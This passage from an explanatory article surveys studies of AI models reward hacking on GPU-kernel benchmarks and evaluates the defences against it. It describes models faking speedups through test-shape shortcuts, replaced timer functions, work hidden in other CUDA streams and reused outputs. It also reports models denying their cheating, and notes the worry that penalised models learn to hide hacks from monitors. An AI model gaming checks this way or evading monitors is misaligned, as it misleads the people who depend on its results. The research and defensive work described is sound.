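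Answers are less consistent across other models and tasks. METR found that on some tasks o3 reliably defended its hacks as what the user wanted. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in cybersecurity tests in 2026, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Asking a model whether it cheated can therefore produce useful evidence, but a denial doesn't show that the model didn't cheat.

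### Where the reward comes from

Kevin and CUDA-L1 were trained with a reward for each kernel, whereas o3 received no reward during METR's test. METR therefore notes that "reward hacking" is a loose term here, but uses it because it is common. METR believes o3 learned to cheat during training, where cheating did earn reward, and then also cheated on tests that resembled its training.

METR inferred this from o3's behavior and did not observe its training. The kernel studies show that automatic scoring can reward this kind of code, which makes the explanation plausible, but they can't show what OpenAI's training rewarded.

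### Why punishing detected hacks can backfire

If a model learned to cheat because training rewarded it, one remedy is to have another model look for hacks and penalize them. METR warns that this still rewards any hack the monitor misses, so further training may leave only the subtle hacks and may teach the model to hide its reasoning from the monitor. METR cites OpenAI research in which a model trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheated in ways that were harder to detect, but METR also calls for more experiments.

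Suppose a monitor catches 60% of hacks, close to the accuracy DeepReinforce reported for its checker. If a hack gets a reward of 10 when the monitor misses it and zero otherwise, its average reward is 4. A real kernel that matches PyTorch's speed gets 1.3 under Kevin's scoring, so hacking is still the better strategy. All of the reward for hacking comes from the kinds of hack that the monitor can't recognize.

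METR's alternative is to use the monitor to find the flaw, then repair the scoring code without punishing the model. For example, once the timer waits for every CUDA stream, moving work to a second stream no longer hides it, even if nobody detects the attempt. Similarly, running the new kernel before the reference removes the benefit of reusing leftover memory.

Kevin's bans on PyTorch calls are closer to punishment. A score of zero becomes a negative advantage whenever another attempt at the same task scores above zero, so training discourages the banned code. But a fixed ban on a known operation is harder to fool than a model's judgment, and the task did require CUDA. The risk is greater with checks for whether a kernel does anything useful. METR admits that repairing the scorer is more difficult, and repairs work only for flaws that someone has found.

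### Do newer models still do this?

Models released after o3 still cheat, although the broadest evidence comes from tasks other than writing kernels. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro in eight such settings. Every model exploited flaws in most of them. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models did so least often.

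The same study supports METR's suspicion about training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model cheated more, by 32% to 170%. The effect was strongest in coding. But some of the earlier models struggled with the more complicated tasks, so part of the increase may reflect a greater ability to cheat.

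One of the later models was QwQ-32B, which Baronio and colleagues adopted partly to reduce hacking. The two findings are compatible. A stronger model can solve more tasks without cheating, but the training that made it stronger may also have made it more likely to cheat on the tasks it can't solve.

Models were still cheating in mid-2026. On its own software tasks, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, much as o3 had looked for the grader's result. METR took some comfort in how openly the model misbehaved. It wrote that it might worry more if a future model showed far less cheating, because that model could have learned to evade detection.

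## What the 2026 audits found and which defences worked

In 2026, several groups rescored large sets of generated kernels under stricter rules to measure how much false speedups add to published scores. The cases from 2025 had shown only how models obtained such speedups. The groups' results vary widely, partly because the groups define cheating differently.

### GPT-5.5's 374x ReLU kernel

Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford released KernelBench-Verified in July 2026. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for five kernels per KernelBench task and kept the fastest correct one. The highest speedup was 374x, for GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel.

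The task's test values were all between 0 and 1. ReLU changes only negative numbers, so the correct output was always the same as the input. GPT-5.5's code checked whether the input had the shape used in the test, 4096 by 393,216, and if so returned it unchanged. For any other shape, it ran a real ReLU kernel.

Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate because the condition exactly matches the test setup. GPT-5.5 had seen that setup, since KernelBench's prompt includes the input generator. Testing more shapes would not catch the problem, because the real kernel in the other branch would return a correct answer for every new shape.

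The hidden tests in KernelBench-Verified therefore keep the shape and change the values. A kernel must give correct results on four versions of the input:

- the original values
- the values multiplied by 3, which can expose overflow and rounding errors that grow with the size of the numbers
- the values multiplied by 0.01, which can expose errors near zero
- the values multiplied by -1, which exposes code that assumes positive numbers

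The negated inputs caught the most failures, including the ReLU kernel. But a kernel can fail these tests without cheating. Another of GPT-5.5's kernels had an ordinary numerical bug. It computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, a textbook formula that loses precision when the two terms are nearly equal. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs and 0.236 on the tripled ones.

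### How much of the lost speedup was cheating?

Zhang and colleagues also changed the baseline. Recent Nvidia GPUs have Tensor Cores, units that multiply small blocks of matrices quickly. They can handle ordinary 32-bit numbers in a format called TF32, which keeps 19 of the 32 bits. This can make a large matrix multiplication up to eight times faster, with little loss of accuracy for neural networks. PyTorch users can turn on TF32 with one line of code, but KernelBench's standard reference runs without it. A generated kernel could therefore appear much faster just by calling Nvidia's matrix library with TF32 enabled.

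With the new baseline and the hidden tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, so its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch. It was still the best of the seven models.

The baseline lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup more than the hidden tests did. On Level 2, the baseline cut the average from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the hidden tests then cut it to 0.85x. On Level 1, where shortcuts like the ReLU one are easiest, the hidden tests cut the average from 1.37x to 1.17x, and the baseline then cut it to 0.90x.

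Counting by task gives a similar result. The new baseline alone affected 21.2% of the 250 tasks, the hidden tests alone affected 11.6%, and both affected 2.4%. A task counts as affected if, for any of the seven models, the new baseline at least halved the speedup or a kernel passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. These figures are not rates of cheating by GPT-5.5, and the hidden-test figures include honest bugs. Much of the inflation in speedups came from unfairly comparing kernels that used TF32, which may be correct, with a reference that ran without it.

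GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63x on Level 2 in BF16 under the same hidden tests, so its 0.88x result doesn't show that it can't write fast kernels. PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default for BF16. Multiplication is faster in this format, so moving data takes up more of the running time and fusion saves more. The models also couldn't revise their code after seeing an error or a timing.

### Why the remaining cases are hard to judge

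After both corrections, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to check whether each one was legitimate, and both models flagged the same six. The team reviewed these manually and cleared two, which had only hard-coded a loop length to match the task's dimensions. They classified the other four as hacks.

One of the four computes a cumulative product, which replaces each number in a row with the product of all the numbers up to that point. Each row has 32,768 numbers between 0 and 1, so the running product usually becomes too small for a 32-bit number within the first 150 steps and is rounded to zero. GPT-5.5's kernel fills the output with zeros in advance and stops working on a row once its product reaches zero. It ran 4.3 times faster than PyTorch.

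The two judges rejected it for different reasons. Claude's reason was that the kernel would fail on inputs whose product never reaches zero, such as numbers of 1 or more. This is wrong, because on such inputs the loop never stops early and the kernel computes every product. GPT-5.5's reason was a much narrower problem. If an infinity or an invalid value came after the zero, PyTorch would return an invalid result, but the kernel would still return zero.

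The answer is therefore correct for ordinary finite numbers, because zero times anything is zero. Only the speedup depends on the test data, since the early exit would save nothing on a row where the product never reached zero. Zhang and colleagues still count the kernel as a hack because they believe GPT-5.5 exploited its knowledge of the inputs. It could equally be a sensible optimization that happens to run especially fast on the test data. Tripling the inputs would usually have made the product grow instead of shrink, but the team had dropped that test for this task because the reference itself did not give finite results.

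Kimi K2.6's kernel for hinge loss, a measure of classification error, wrongly matched the target values to the rows of a table instead of the columns. It still passed every hidden test, because the task averages about a billion random entries and the mistake barely changed the result. The mistake could easily have been unintentional.

The official count of four hacks, or 0.9% of the surviving kernels, is probably too low. The two judges flagged 48 kernels between them but agreed on only six. According to Zhang and colleagues, the eight kernels that only Claude flagged contain incorrect algebra, but their results fell within the tolerance. If wrong code like the hinge-loss kernel counts as a hack, those eight should too, which would bring the total to 12, or 2.6%.

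To fix the four cases, the team removed the input generator and all exact sizes from the prompt and asked for new kernels. None of the new kernels contained the old shortcut. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the team tested only four tasks and a new attempt with the original prompt might also have avoided the shortcut. Hiding the sizes can also rule out legitimate optimisations. One of the two kernels that the team cleared was 2.2 times faster than PyTorch partly because its code fixed the number of channels at 64.

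### Lowered precision and altered timers

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, studied AI agents that could submit kernels repeatedly and build on earlier solutions. Their benchmark, which Nvidia released in March, has 235 tasks taken from 124 recent AI models. Its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

| Type of hack | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
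| Lowered precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work hidden in another CUDA stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reused output from an earlier run | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

In the largest and most debatable category, the kernel calculated with 16-bit numbers and converted the result back to the 32 bits that the task specified. Lin and colleagues allow this in some cases if the result stays within a tight tolerance. Zhang and colleagues treat the lower precision of TF32 as normal practice and let the reference use it too. Hari and colleagues let their agents use 16-bit arithmetic on 32-bit tasks. Without this category, the rejection rate would be about 8%.

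Altering a timing function is much harder to justify. The submission replaces the function that reads the GPU's timer with one that returns a shorter time, so even a slow kernel appears fast.

Some of the other rejected code may have been accidental. In one case, an agent used a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU work that a program can replay with little overhead. The kernel ran while the program was making the recording, but in a stream that the recording didn't cover. The first output was therefore correct, but every later replay did no work and finished almost instantly. Lin and colleagues call this a sophisticated exploit, but a programmer who forgot to pass the right stream to the kernel would get the same result.

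### Do stronger models game the benchmark more?

In the same study as their review of Sakana's archive, Hari and colleagues gave three models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2) 40 attempts at each of 59 KernelBench tasks. In some setups, the models wrote in μCUTLASS, a small language in which they choose the main features of a kernel and a compiler produces the detailed code. GPT-5.2's average speedup with μCUTLASS was 2.85x after filtering and would have been 5.34x without it.

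The filters removed attempts that a model judge labeled as gaming, such as kernels that skipped part of the computation or returned a stored output. They also removed answers that only called PyTorch's library operations. Those answers work, but the study was about writing new kernels. Library-only answers caused most of the inflation for GPT-5-mini with μCUTLASS, whose average would have risen from 1.27x to 2.28x without that filter. Gaming was the main cause for GPT-5.2.

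Hari and colleagues conclude that more capable models game more, and cite 306 excluded attempts for GPT-5.2 against 113 for GPT-5-mini. This comparison is misleading. GPT-5.2 was using μCUTLASS and GPT-5-mini wasn't, and the 113 matches the number of library-only answers in GPT-5-mini's setup, which had just nine gaming labels. When GPT-5-mini used μCUTLASS, it had 345 library-only answers and 50 gaming labels. That makes 395 exclusions, more than GPT-5.2 had. (The study elsewhere gives 314 as the highest total for any setup, so its counts don't fully agree.)

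The gaming labels alone do support the claim, because the stronger model, GPT-5.2, received more of them. It received between 104 and 139 labels per setup just for returning constant or stored outputs, while GPT-5-mini received between 3 and 50 for gaming of every kind. GPT-5-mini fell back on PyTorch more often than GPT-5.2 did.

An agent that had found a shortcut tended to keep using it in later attempts at the same task. Hari and colleagues call this inherited gaming, and it was more common with the stronger models. The same feedback made false kernels dangerous in Sakana's search.

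### Gains that disappear on held-out tests

More optimization can also widen the gap between the score an agent sees and its score on held-out tests. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study presented at ICLR 2026, let agents optimize code against one set of tests, then scored the results on a held-out set they couldn't access. In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimizations, the visible score improved but the held-out score did not. Across the study, the reward hacking rate rose from 26.4% after 10 optimization steps to 57.8% after 100.

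These figures are much higher than the 14.5% from SOL-ExecBench because the definition of reward hacking is broader. It includes kernels that an agent has tuned too closely to the visible tests, even if they compute the right answer and their code contains no trick. The study is good evidence that gains on the visible tests often fail to carry over, but it doesn't show that agents cheated in three quarters of cases.

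*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote its own research agents and selected among them by score. In tests on 38 combinations of kernel and training context not used for selection, later agents hacked less often than earlier ones. The system selected agents using a separate score from the one they optimized. This may have helped, but the experiment doesn't show which changes reduced the hacking.

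### What each defence catches

| Defence | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Varied input values | Code that relies on the sign or size of the test values | Constant answers, and errors that average out |
| New memory addresses for each run | Stored answers that code looks up by address | Skipped computation |
| Checks on timers, threads and streams | Altered timers and hidden work | Wrong or constant answers |
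| Hardware limit | Impossibly short times | False speedups that stay above the limit |
| Model judges | Tricks that no fixed rule covers | Subtle errors, and they also reject some good kernels |
| Instructions in the prompt | Most library-only answers | Much of the gaming |
| Tests in real serving software | Hidden work, and errors that harm the whole model | Shortcuts that happen to work for that model |

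Varying the test inputs can't expose a kernel that skips the computation if the task's correct output is always zero. Zhang and colleagues removed three such tasks from Level 2. GPT-5.5 had returned zeros for all three, with speedups of 34x to 235x.

Runtime checks don't need to recognize a trick in the code. The SOL-ExecBench harness moves the input to a new memory address before each timed run, so a kernel can't use the old address to look up a stored answer. It also checks that the timing functions haven't been replaced. But Lin and colleagues ban multiple streams, which rules out some legitimate kernels.

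A tighter tolerance can raise a model's average speedup. When Zhang and colleagues reduced theirs from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of Level 1 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90x to 1.25x. The stricter test had mostly removed tasks with very long sums, where rounding errors are larger and GPT-5.5's kernels were slow.

Hari and colleagues flagged any time more than 10% below the hardware limit, but this caught few kernels because most gaming kernels weren't that fast. Lin and colleagues treat such a time as a reason to inspect the kernel, since their limit is based only on the sizes of the inputs and can't account for legitimate savings that depend on the inputs' values.

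Model judges can fill some of these gaps, but the cumulative-product case shows that two judges can agree on a verdict even when one has the facts wrong. In some submissions to SOL-ExecBench, agents also disguised machine code as ordinary text, which a judge reading the source can't follow. Lin and colleagues therefore have a person review every kernel before it enters the benchmark's baseline.

Instructions are the easiest defence to add and the least reliable. Hari and colleagues repeated their GPT-5-mini experiments with prompts that prohibited gaming and library-only answers. With μCUTLASS and no other guidance, library-only answers fell from 345 to 51, but gaming rose from 50 to 95. Over all four setups, library-only answers fell from 536 to 95, while gaming labels rose from 97 to 126, with increases in two setups and decreases in the other two. The rise may be chance, because each setup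 ran only once with the new prompt and an agent that finds a shortcut early can repeat it dozens of times. Still, the results show no consistent reduction in gaming. In the ICLR study, asking agents to criticize their own work lowered the KernelBench hacking rate by 17 to 19 points in some cases and increased hacking in others.

More recent systems combine several defences. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (November 2026) describes one that inspects code before compiling it and prevents kernels from reading leftover reference outputs. The system also includes instructions against cheating, but its designers don't count these as enforcement. Language models can also help repair the test code. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), Zhong, Segal and colleagues used this approach to block every known exploit they tried on KernelBench, though such repairs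 can also block legitimate kernels.

### Testing kernels inside real software

*RealisticTritonBench* tests each kernel in the software that would use it. Its 31 tasks come from changes that developers made to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models for users. The new kernel replaces the original, and a separate program sends requests to the model and measures how long the responses take. If a kernel moves work to a hidden stream, either the work finishes before the response and the timer includes it, or the model gets a wrong result. The kernel also can't alter the timer, which runs in another process.

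These arguments are convincing, but the researchers didn't measure how often models tried to cheat or whether any succeeded. They did show how little an isolated test can reveal. On average, the five models passed all the unit tests on 43% of tasks, but met the full requirements for accuracy and speed on only 19%. One kernel passed every unit test but added numbers in an order that varied from run to run. The resulting errors were tiny, but they built up over many layers and thousands of steps until the model using the kernel did worse on school mathematics problems.

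The full test also has a weakness. A kernel passes if the software runs at least 98% as fast with it as with the developers' finished version, so a much slower kernel could pass when it accounts for only a small part of the response time.
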